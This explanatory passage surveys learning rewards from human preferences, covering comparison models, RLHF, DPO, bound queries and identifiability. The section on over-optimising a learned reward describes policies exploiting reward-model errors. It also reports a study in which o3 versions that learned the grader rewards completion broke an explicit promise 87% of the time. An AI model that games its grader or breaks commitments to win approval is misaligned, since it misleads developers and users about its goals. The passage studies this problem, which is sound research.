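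## Inferring rewards from comparisons

When roadworks close route A, the cart can't infer from the earlier trip along A whether to take B or C, but it can find out by asking the user one question. If the user never makes mistakes and prefers B to C, then y ≥ 3. This removes the lower half of the rectangle of possible rewards, leaving 24 of its 48 units of area, and the cart should take B.

Some comparisons are much less informative. Preferring A to B rules out only the corner where y is greater than x, which has an area of 8. Mistakes weaken the evidence further. If the true rewards are x = 6 and y = 5 and β = 1, the user picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731, and so wrongly picks B more than a quarter of the time. Repeating the question helps the system estimate this probability, from which it can calculate the difference between the two rewards, log(0.731/0.269) = 1. But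 no number of repetitions can distinguish (6, 5) from (4, 3), because the difference is the same. Comparisons with C can distinguish them, because C's reward is already known.

### Policies, rankings and reward functions

Wirth and colleagues divide PbRL methods by what they fit to the user's answers, which may be a policy, a model that ranks the options, or a reward function.

One way to fit a policy directly is to keep a probability distribution over policies. A policy gains probability when its trajectories look more like the ones the user preferred than the ones the user rejected. This requires a similarity measure for trajectories, which is hard to define for many tasks. Another way is to compare policies with each other and keep the ones the user prefers. This needs no similarity measure, but the system can't reuse an answer about two policies to judge a third, so it has to ask a great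 many questions.

A ranking model predicts which of two actions the user would prefer in a given state. The system combines these predictions by voting and takes the action with the most votes. It learns an order but not how much better one action is than another.

A reward function can score trajectories that the user has never seen, so the user has to answer fewer questions. According to *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), methods that learn a reward function may also need less data than a direct search over policies, because they extract more information from each answer. But any error in the estimated rewards carries over to the policy. Early methods mostly represented the reward as a weighted sum of features, while the 2024 review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* concentrates on neural networks fitted with the Bradley-Terry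 model.

The user can compare single actions, states or whole trajectories. Comparing actions makes the computation easy, since the system only has to take the preferred action in each state, but the user has to foresee where each action will lead. With whole trajectories the user can see the outcome, which is probably why most methods use them. The system then has to work out which steps led the user to prefer one trajectory over the other.

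### Early experiments without human judges

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed how much information a learner wastes by looking only for the best action. They started from a method that tries every action in a sample of states, follows the current policy afterwards, and records which action did best. It then trains a classifier on the best actions. If no action is significantly better than all the others, the method discards everything it has learned about that state. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the classifier with a ranking model, which can learn from any pair of actions where one is clearly better.

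They tested the classifier and the ranking model on two standard problems, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. With nine actions to choose from, the classifier could use 27% of the sampled states in the pendulum task and 15% in the car task, compared with 78% and 54% for the ranking model. As the number of actions grew, the classifier succeeded less often, while the ranking model's success rate hardly changed.

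These tests derived their rankings from numerical rewards, but a second study used none. It simulated chemotherapy, in which stronger doses shrink the tumour but poison the patient. Earlier researchers using the same simulation had given a death a reward of −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues said only that survival is better than death, and that one surviving patient's treatment is better than another's if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. If each treatment does better on one measure, the two are incomparable. No single reward function can express this, because it would give each treatment a number, and two numbers are always either equal or ordered.

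The system trained on 1,000 simulated patients, choosing among four doses each month for six months. On 200 new patients, its policy led to a lower death rate than random dosing or any fixed dose. The study shows that a system can learn from incomplete rankings, but it doesn't show that doctors would give consistent ones, because a rule supplied all the comparisons.

In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues learned a score for whole trajectories. They grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each trajectory by a list u, the share of time it spent in each cluster. No designer had to supply features. The score is w·u, and the system looks for small weights w that satisfy

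w·u(preferred) − w·u(rejected) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

for every answer. This is the kind of linear inequality that defines a feasible reward set, with a margin of 1 and an allowance ξ for answers that don't fit. The system pays a penalty for each allowance, so one mistaken answer doesn't eliminate the true weights for good.

After each answer, the robot updates w and picks the next policy based on how much improvement it is likely to bring. Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's IRL method on the car problem and a version of the chemotherapy simulation. The IRL method started with an expert trajectory and found an optimal policy within two rounds on chemotherapy and about seven on the car. APRIL matched it after 15 rounds on both problems, with one yes-or-no answer per round. A formula again stood in for the expert.

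### Learning from people watching video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought in human judges and much harder tasks. Their system runs a loop:

1. A policy acts in the environment, and the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from its trajectories.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them. The system drops pairs that the person can't compare.
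3. A neural network r̂ learns to predict the choices.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much r̂ as possible, which produces new behaviour and new clips.

In practice, these steps run at the same time. For the third step, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 converts the sums of r̂ over the two clips into P(1 over 2), the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1. The network minimises

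loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

where the sum runs over all the recorded comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0. If they called the clips equal, both are one half. The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, which the regret preference model disputes.

Suppose the network starts by giving routes A and B the same reward, and the user picks A. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Raising A's estimate one unit above B's cuts the loss to 0.31, and a larger gap would cut it further. Answers in favour of B narrow the gap. If the user picks A 73.1% of the time, the average loss is lowest when A's estimate is exactly 1 above B's.

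Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708 and caps every prediction at 95%. They did this because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, whereas under the plain formula the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference in reward grows.

They tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the system and using it only to measure success. On the robotics tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 human comparisons. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, it did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons, were more mixed. The system learned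 a good deal on most games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the algorithm that had the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

Each answer took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. This was the most persuasive result at the time. However, the evidence is limited because each human-feedback curve came from a single run, and the researchers themselves supplied the answers for two of the robotics tasks and all the new behaviours.

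Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what mattered. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, even when the scores were the true totals. Single frames were much less informative than clips. The system did badly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to very long rallies.

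### Reward models for language models

Several teams scaled this method up to language models between 2019 and 2022 (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a language model, the prompt is the state s and the whole response is a single action a, so the task has one step, like the cart task.

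Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses. The resulting model, π₀, then writes two responses to each prompt and annotators choose between them. A second network, the reward model, usually starts as a copy of π₀ with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to make the average of

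r(s, a) − κ log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

as large as possible. The second term penalises moving away from π₀, and κ sets the size of the penalty. (Most papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with the user's reliability.) The penalty keeps the responses varied and close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

Annotators may also rank several responses at once. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons.

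By 2026 these rewards came from automated sources as well as people. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which a language model makes the comparisons. For coding, developers also use automated graders that check, for example, whether a program passes its tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chat models trained on human feedback from coding models trained on such checks, and reports that leading developers are still greatly expanding reinforcement learning.

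### What happens when a system optimises a learned reward too hard

A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that maximises it seeks out the responses that it overrates. If those responses are rare in the training data, nothing has corrected the error. The penalty in the formula above limits the damage, and a small calculation shows how much depends on κ. The best policy for that formula is

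π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/κ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose π₀ answers a question correctly 49% of the time, says it doesn't know 50% of the time and invents an answer 1% of the time. These answers are worth 5, 3 and 1 to the user. The reward model scores the first two correctly, but its training data contains hardly any invented answers, and it scores them at 6.

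| Penalty κ | Chance of an invented answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.82 | 4.58 |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 5.10 | 4.45 |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 5.75 | 1.99 |

Mild optimisation helps the user, because it replaces "I don't know" with correct answers. As κ falls further, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward drops well below its starting point. A developer who watched only the learned reward would think training was going well. The same problem caused the endless rallies in Pong, where the reward network had captured only part of the true reward and no new comparisons arrived to correct it.

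Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may do what its grader rewards because it has learned to aim for the grader's approval. Even an accurate reward model doesn't rule this out, because a model that aims for approval behaves exactly like one with its developers' goals as long as the grader rewards the right things.

To separate the two, they fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other's the roles are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that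 the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. So as reinforcement learning went on, this model's behaviour depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

The grader in these documents was an automated code scorer, so the percentages don't show how often chat models trained on human comparisons would do the same. The underlying problem still applies to those models because a reward model is also a grader. More comparisons can improve the reward model's scores without changing the policy's goal.

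### Learning a reward without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage are both unnecessary if the aim is to solve the penalised problem above. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(s, a) = κ log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) + κ log Z(s)

Z(s) is very expensive to compute for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only uses differences in reward, so it cancels. If the annotator prefers a₁ to a₂, the loss becomes

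−log σ( κ log(π(a₁ | s)/π₀(a₁ | s)) − κ log(π(a₂ | s)/π₀(a₂ | s)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Everything in it is a probability that the language model or π₀ can supply. Training on this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order.

The policy's probabilities still encode the reward. In the example with κ = 1, training raises the chance of a correct answer from 49% to 83.8% and cuts the chance of "I don't know" from 50% to 11.6%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.54 and −1.46, which differ by 2, as do the rewards of 5 and 3. DPO does not fit neatly into Wirth and colleagues' classification, because it trains a policy directly but also yields a reward function.

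DPO did as well as or better than the usual procedure in tests of sentiment control, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes its training as simpler and more stable. However, Khorasani and colleagues note that DPO tends to make a model nearly deterministic, which reduces the variety of its responses. This happens because the loss keeps falling as the probability of a rejected response approaches zero. They add that the theory behind DPO covers only one-step choices and tasks where the outcome of each action is certain.

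Khorasani and colleagues' method also avoids a reward model, but it works when outcomes are random. In six simulated control tasks, it matched or beat a strong algorithm that used numerical rewards. However, the system generated its comparisons from its own estimates of those rewards, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with human answers. Contrastive preference learning is another extension to longer tasks, based on the regret preference model.

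### The cost of learning while acting

If the user has to live with the system's behaviour while it learns, the speed of learning matters. Theorists measure it by cumulative regret. Suppose that in each round the system tries two policies and the user says which trajectory was better. Adding up the shortfalls of both policies gives

cumulative regret = Σₜ [(V* − V(πₜ)) + (V* − V(πₜ′))]

where V* is the value of the best policy and πₜ and πₜ′ are the two policies tried in round t. If this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round falls to zero.

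For the cart with x = 6 and y = 5, a round comparing A with B loses 1 unit of reward, and one comparing B with C loses 1 + 3 = 4. Comparing A with A loses nothing but gives no information, so a system that settles on one route too early may never discover a better one. The loss also depends on the user's reliability. At β = 0.1, the user picks A over B only 52.5% of the time instead of 73.1%. The number of answers needed to detect a majority grows with the inverse square of its distance from one half, so the system needs more than 80 times as many answers.

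*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) gives an algorithm for keeping cumulative regret low when the system knows neither the user's preferences nor how the environment responds to its actions. The algorithm is optimistic, so it plans as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence allows. If an option turns out badly, the user's answers correct the estimate. The analysis also allows for users whose judgement of a trajectory isn't the sum of their judgements of its steps, like the coin collector in the maze. For these users, the best action may depend on what has already happened as well as on the current state.

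*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that sees only the total reward of each trajectory, then extends the results to a learner that sees only comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both learners have the same guarantee on how much data they need to find a nearly optimal policy. This suggests that comparisons need not be a much poorer guide than numerical scores, though an unreliable user can still cause problems in practice.

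### Pessimism when there are no more questions

Optimism is dangerous when the system learns from a fixed set of comparisons, because it can't ask for another comparison that would correct a mistake. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that even the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is neither optimistic nor pessimistic, can produce a bad policy in this setting.

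In the cart example, suppose the true rewards are x = 5 and y = 1, β is 1, and the records contain 1,000 comparisons between A and C but only one between B and C. The estimate of x will be close to 5. The single answer about B will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12%. If it is wrong, the most likely value of y is the highest one allowed, which is 6. The system then sends the cart along B on every trip and loses 4 each time. Collecting more comparisons between A and C wouldn't help.

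Zhu, Jordan and Jiao address this by choosing the policy using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest value that fits the data reasonably well. For A this is about 4.8. One answer gives very little information about B, so its pessimistic value stays near 0, and the cart takes A. They prove that a pessimistic policy is close to the best achievable if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Coverage matters because, if B were really worth 6, a pessimistic system with the same records would still take A and miss the better route.

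This gives a reason for the penalty used in training language models, which also keeps a policy near the behaviour that annotators have judged. But the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from π₀, while a pessimistic estimate depends on how uncertain the reward is. These can differ because a response can be rare under π₀ even though annotators have judged many like it.

### When many of the answers are wrong

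Pessimism guards against missing comparisons, but a fixed dataset may also contain wrong ones. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites studies in which annotators disagreed about 25% of the time. A mistaken answer pushes a Bradley-Terry reward in the wrong direction, most strongly when the model had assigned the right answer a high probability.

The SARA method splits the pairs into a set of all the preferred trajectories and a set of all the rejected ones. It then trains a neural network to summarise each set so that the two summaries are easy to tell apart. The reward for a new trajectory is its similarity to the summary of the preferred set. A few mislabelled trajectories have little effect because they don't resemble the rest of their set.

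Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on simulated walking and kitchen tasks with a few hundred human comparisons each, reversing 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers. On one hopping task, SARA's score fell only from 84.7 to 82.9 as the error rate rose from 0% to 20%, while the score of the Preference Transformer, a Bradley-Terry method, fell from 74.5 to 49.8. Over six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat the Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 cases, by an average of 5.5 points. With no answers reversed, SARA was sometimes much worse than other methods. On another hopping task, it scored 80.5 and a method that trains the policy directly scored 108.1, though that method fell to 28.9 at a 20% error rate.

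The advantage is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but the test treats the 24 cases as independent, though they come from only six tasks. The artificial errors were also random, whereas under the noisy-choice model people make most of their mistakes on close calls, where a wrong answer does less harm. Breaking up the pairs also discards information, since a mediocre trajectory that beat a terrible one goes into the same set as an excellent one. SARA therefore looks most useful when the answers are unreliable and the system can't ask for more.

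## Asking whether a reward exceeds a number

Even repeated comparisons of A with B only show the difference between x and y. A bound query, "is r(s, a) ≥ b?", concerns a single reward, and the user's answer makes b either a lower or an upper bound on that reward.

For the cart, "is x ≥ 6?" cuts the range of x in half, so either answer removes 24 of the 48 units of area. If the system keeps asking about the midpoint, the range after n answers is 8/2ⁿ, and four answers fix x to within half a unit. The cart may not need nearly that much precision. If the user says yes to the first question, A is at least as good as B, which is worth at most 6, and better than C. The cart should then take A, even though x could still be anything from 6 to 10. If the user says no, any of the three routes could be best, so the choice of reward and threshold greatly affects how soon the system can stop asking.

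### Turning the number into a choice

A user may wonder what a reward of 6 means. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses the standard answer from decision theory. The system fixes the values of two anchor outcomes, usually the best and the worst, and measures everything else against them. It can do this because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the user's preferences.

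Suppose the worst possible delivery is worth 0 and the best is worth 10. As a standard gamble, "is x ≥ 6?" asks whether the user would rather have route A for certain or a 60% chance of the best delivery and a 40% chance of the worst. For other anchors, the chance of the best outcome that matches a threshold b is

p = (b − worst) / (best − worst)

On this scale, route C's value of 3 means that the user would be equally happy with C and with a 30% chance of the best delivery.

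In the traditional standard gamble, the user names the probability at which the two options are equally good. Braziunas and Boutilier's bound query fixes the probability in advance, so the user only has to choose between them. Both versions assume that people judge a lottery by its average value. Someone who picks A just because it is certain may say yes when x is below 6.

### Comparing with an option of known value

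A bound query is a comparison in which one option has a known value. Asking the user to choose between A and C is an example. C is worth exactly 3, so preferring A means that x ≥ 3, and preferring C means that x ≤ 3. The lottery works the same way because the system knows its value. A demonstration can set the same kind of bound if the user passes over an option with a known value.

A comparison with route C alone can only test the threshold 3, while comparisons with lotteries can test any threshold between 0 and 10. The lotteries don't have to include the worst outcome. A lottery with a 3/7 chance of the best delivery and a 4/7 chance of route C is also worth 6, and some users may find it easier to picture because they know route C.

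The noisy-choice model applies to bound queries too, with b as the value of the known option. If x is really 6.5 and β = 1, the user answers "is x ≥ 3?" correctly 97% of the time but "is x ≥ 6?" only 62% of the time. Repeated halving moves the threshold towards the true value, so the questions tend to get harder as the interval shrinks.

### Are these questions too hard?

Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, object that bound queries can be difficult to answer. Braziunas and Boutilier partly agree, since they consider it usually much easier to compare two outcomes than to compare one outcome with a lottery. In the cart example, choosing between A and B requires the user to think about two routes, while the gamble adds two extreme deliveries and a probability.

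The usual reply is that a yes-or-no question is much easier to answer than a request for a number. A user who has no idea whether x is 7 or 8 may still be sure that it is more than 4. This is a good reason to ask whether the reward exceeds a number instead of asking for the reward directly, but it doesn't show that a question about a lottery is as easy to answer as an ordinary comparison.

A disadvantage of ordinary comparisons is that the system can't choose the threshold. Learning that the user prefers A to C, for example, removes only 6 units of area from the cart's rectangle. A bound query that removes half of the area with either answer may be worth some extra effort from the user. Braziunas and Boutilier describe a general trade-off in which easy questions often provide little information and informative ones take more effort to answer. It seems sensible to use a known option such as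 C when its value happens to be a useful threshold, and a lottery otherwise.

### When the user can only rank the rewards

Some users can't or won't compare an outcome with a lottery. *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* (Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier) gives the example of a doctor who can say that a patient is "doing well" or in a critical condition but is unlikely to put a precise number on either. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) shows how a system can plan for such a user by starting with only the order of the rewards and asking for a comparison when the order isn't enough.

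The reward levels are r₁ < r₂ < … < r_k. Each state-action pair's level is known, but the levels' numerical values are not. Since the scale is arbitrary, the system can set r₁ = 0 and r_k = 1, which leaves k − 2 unknown numbers. The feasible reward set contains all values of these numbers that keep the levels in order, and it forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

For each policy, the system keeps a list v of k numbers, where vᵢ is the average discounted number of times the policy earns level i. The policy's value is v·r, the usual product of frequencies and rewards, with the frequencies grouped by level.

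Ordinary value iteration finds the best policy by passing over the states again and again. In each pass, it works out the value of every action from the previous pass's estimates and keeps the highest. Interactive Value Iteration does the same with lists of counts. For action a in state s, the new list is

v = e(s, a) + γ Σ P(t | s, a) v(t)

where e(s, a) has a 1 at the level that the action earns and zeros elsewhere, and the sum runs over the possible next states t. Numbers are easy to compare, but lists may not be, so the algorithm compares two lists v and v′ in up to three steps:

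1. It counts from the top. If v has at least as many rewards of level j or better as v′, for every j, then v is at least as good whatever the levels are worth.
2. It finds the smallest value of (v − v′)·r over the whole polytope, which is a linear programme. If the result is zero or more, v is at least as good under every reward function that remains. It then repeats the test with v and v′ swapped.
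3. If the lists are still undecided, it asks the user. The answer adds a linear inequality, (v − v′)·r ≥ 0 or the reverse, and the polytope shrinks.

Suppose trips can be bad, fair or good, worth 0, m and 1, with no discounting. One plan leads to a bad trip and a good one, and another leads to two fair trips. Counting trips from the best category down doesn't show which plan is better, because the first has more good trips and the second has more trips that are at least fair. The difference in value is 1 − 2m, which could be positive or negative, so the system has to ask the user. If the user prefers two fair trips, m is at least 1/2. The comparison bounds m as a standard gamble would, with repeated trips in place of probabilities.

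The system can now work out that three fair trips beat one good trip and two bad ones, because 3m is at least 1.5. It would still need to ask whether three fair trips beat two good ones and a bad one, since that depends on whether m is at least 2/3.

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the algorithm finds an optimal policy after at most a polynomial number of questions in the size of the problem. That is far fewer questions than having the user judge policies one at a time, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially. But a polynomial number can still be far more questions than anyone would answer. The algorithm also needs a user who never makes a mistake, a requirement that Weng and colleagues drop in their own version.

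### Asking fewer questions

The original algorithm queries the user as soon as it finds two lists it can't compare. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that this is often too early and made three changes.

The system delays its questions to the user until it has computed the lists for all the actions. If it can't compare v₁ with v₂, but v₃ turns out to be better than both, the user never has to choose between v₁ and v₂.

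They also rank the remaining questions by usefulness. One way to score a question is to count how many other open comparisons each answer would settle, and take the smaller count. Another is to draw 5,000 reward functions at random from the polytope and look for the question that splits them most evenly. The random draws worked slightly better than the alternatives in their tests.

The last change lets the system make small mistakes in the early passes. In pass t, it treats one list as better than another if the linear programme's result is above −e⁻ᵗ, even if that result is slightly negative. Early estimates are rough, so there is little point in asking the user about tiny differences between them. The allowance falls below one ten-millionth by pass 17, and the algorithm can't stop before then.

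Gilbert and colleagues tested these changes on two practical problems. One was the server problem with 90 states and 10 actions. The other, Coach, models a system that helps a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. At each point, the system can do nothing, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The table shows the average number of questions over 20 runs. Each row adds a change to the row above.

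| Version | Servers | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Most useful question first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Small early mistakes allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

The three changes together cut the number of questions by 65% on the server problem and 58% on Coach. On randomly generated problems with 300 states, five actions and ten reward levels, the number fell from about 120 to about 40. The number of questions rose slowly as Gilbert and colleagues added states but much faster as they added reward levels, which makes sense because each new level is another unknown value.

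These counts understate the work involved in practice, because they leave out the ranking of reward levels that the user has to do before the algorithm starts. Ranking 50 levels by pairwise comparison can take more than 200 questions by itself.

The questions may also be harder than they sound. Gilbert and colleagues argue that comparing collections of rewards is much less demanding than writing down a reward function, but they tested their method with simulated answers, which can't measure the effort. With their discount factor of 0.95, the counts in a list add up to nearly 20 in the later passes, and most of them are fractions. A user might have to say whether 3.7 fair trips and 0.4 excellent ones are better than some other mixture, spread over ten levels. Answering such a question is no easier than answering a standard gamble, and probably harder.

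Waiting longer before asking could reduce the number of questions further. In a preliminary test, Gilbert and colleagues let undecided lists build up over three passes and needed only about 25 questions for a problem with 50 states and ten levels, but the number of lists can grow very quickly. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy ask the user nothing until they have approximated the full set of policies that could be best.

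### Rewards that add up from parts

The number of unknowns matters more than the number of states, so a system can save many questions by assuming that rewards add up from a few parts. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC2534 Lecture3*, uses cars as an example. A car's utility is a weighted sum over its attributes:

u(car) = 0.2 · v(colour) + 0.3 · v(doors) + 0.5 · v(power)

Each v runs from 0 for the worst level of its attribute to 1 for the best. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower has the best colour, the best number of doors and a power level worth 0.7, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Three colours, four body types and three engines make 36 different cars. With the best car fixed at 1 and the worst at 0, a system that ignored the additive structure would have 34 unknown utilities. The additive form has six unknowns: the values of the four attribute levels between best and worst,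 and two of the three weights, since the weights must add up to 1.

The questions also get simpler. To find the value of blue, the system can ask whether the user would prefer blue for certain or a lottery between red and grey, with everything else about the car staying the same. The user doesn't have to think about doors or engines. This helps because, as Braziunas and Boutilier note, people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once. Only the weights require questions about whole cars. To find the weight of colour, for example, the system asks about a car with the best colour and the worst of everything else. With n attributes, there are at most 2n such outcomes.

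Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this approach to MDPs. They developed methods for choosing questions about additive rewards and algorithms for finding a robust policy when the rewards are only partly known. They evaluated these methods on autonomic computing, where a system manages its own servers, and on assistive technology.

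In Gilbert and colleagues' versions of these two kinds of problem, the structure reduces how many numbers are needed to specify the reward function. In the server problem, each server's utility depends only on its own demand and its own share of the resources. With three levels of demand and zero to three units of resource, each server needs 12 numbers. If each server also has a fixed penalty for losing a unit, the whole reward function has 26 numbers instead of 900.

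The saving is larger in Coach, which has 15 phases, six levels of delay and seven kinds of help. Each state consists of the phase, the delay and the last prompt, so there are 630 states and 4,410 state-action pairs. But the reward is the sum of bonuses for finishing and for prompt progress and penalties for delay and for intrusive help, so at most 15 numbers determine the reward for all 4,410 pairs. The value of a policy is still linear in these numbers, so a system can use the same inequalities and linear programmes as before.

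Sometimes the designer knows which objectives make up the reward and needs only their weights. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) represents a policy's outcome as a list of scores, one for each objective, and assumes the user's weights are hidden. The system might ask whether the user prefers a driving policy that minimises the expected arrival time or one that minimises the number of turns. The paper gives algorithms that find the best policy for the user within a guaranteed number of these questions.

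Malherbe, Mousseau and colleagues (2026) still describe the additive model as standard, and show that it can be learned even when two people's answers aren't labelled by person. Their procedure puts each question to both people at once. It can recover both sets of preferences, provided that the answers contain no errors and that each attribute's value function consists of straight segments with known endpoints.

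The additive form makes a strong assumption about the user. Suppose all cars have the same engine. Under an additive utility, a coin toss between a red two-door car and a grey estate is then exactly as good as a toss between a grey two-door car and a red estate, because each colour and each body type has the same probability in both tosses. A user who likes red two-door cars but hates red estates would disagree, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

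In such cases, Braziunas and Boutilier group attributes that affect each other, such as colour and body type, and add up utilities over the groups, which may overlap. The user must then think about several attributes at once, and a question about one group must also specify the attributes that share a group with any of its members. Most questions still concern only a small part of the outcome, so the system keeps much of the saving without assuming that the user's tastes are independent.

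## What the answers cannot reveal

When a user who never makes mistakes takes route A, the system learns that x is at least 3 and at least as large as y, and it learns nothing more if the user repeats the trip a thousand times. This is partial identifiability, the condition in which even unlimited data of one kind leaves several reward functions possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains for the main kinds of data.

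### Different rewards with the same best policy

Much of the ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to guide a learner without changing the best policy. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for any state that ends the task. If the reward may also depend on the next state t, the shaped reward is

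r′(s, a, t) = r(s, a, t) + γΦ(t) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the extra terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms add up to −Φ(s₀). The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

Other bonuses can make bad behaviour optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives an example in which a bicycle receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by going round for ever than by reaching the goal. Experimenters in 1998 saw a learner do this, riding in circles around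 its starting point. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each step towards the goal, a step back loses an extra 3 and the loop earns −2. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change that is safe in every environment.

Shaping helps a designer but makes inference harder. Suppose a cart moves between a depot and a market with γ = 0.9, and at each step it can stay where it is or go to the other place. Here are two reward functions:

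| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 1 | 1 |
| Go from the depot to the market | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the market | 2 | 1 |
| Go from the market to the depot | 0 | −10 |

Shaping the first reward function with a potential of 0 at the depot and 10 at the market gives the second. Under the first, staying at the market forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so going there from the depot is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, which beats 10 for never leaving the depot. Under the second, staying at the market is worth 10, and going there from the depot is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The best policy is the same under both, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish the two users, even though the first likes being at the market and the second finds both places equally good and likes the trip.

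### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The table covers unlimited evidence from a single environment. All rows but the last follow Skalse and colleagues, who let rewards depend on the next state. The table omits rewards for impossible steps, since no behaviour reveals them.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
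| Noisy-choice behaviour in every state, β known | Shaping, and the split of an action's average reward among its possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length, β known | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale, and in some tasks everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
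| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The scale, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Bound queries about every reward | Nothing, once user and system share a scale |

For noisy behaviour, Cao and colleagues give a formula for everything that remains open. They assume a user who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and a system that knows the user's policy π exactly. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then makes π optimal and gives each state the long-run value v(s):

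r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(t | s, a) v(t)

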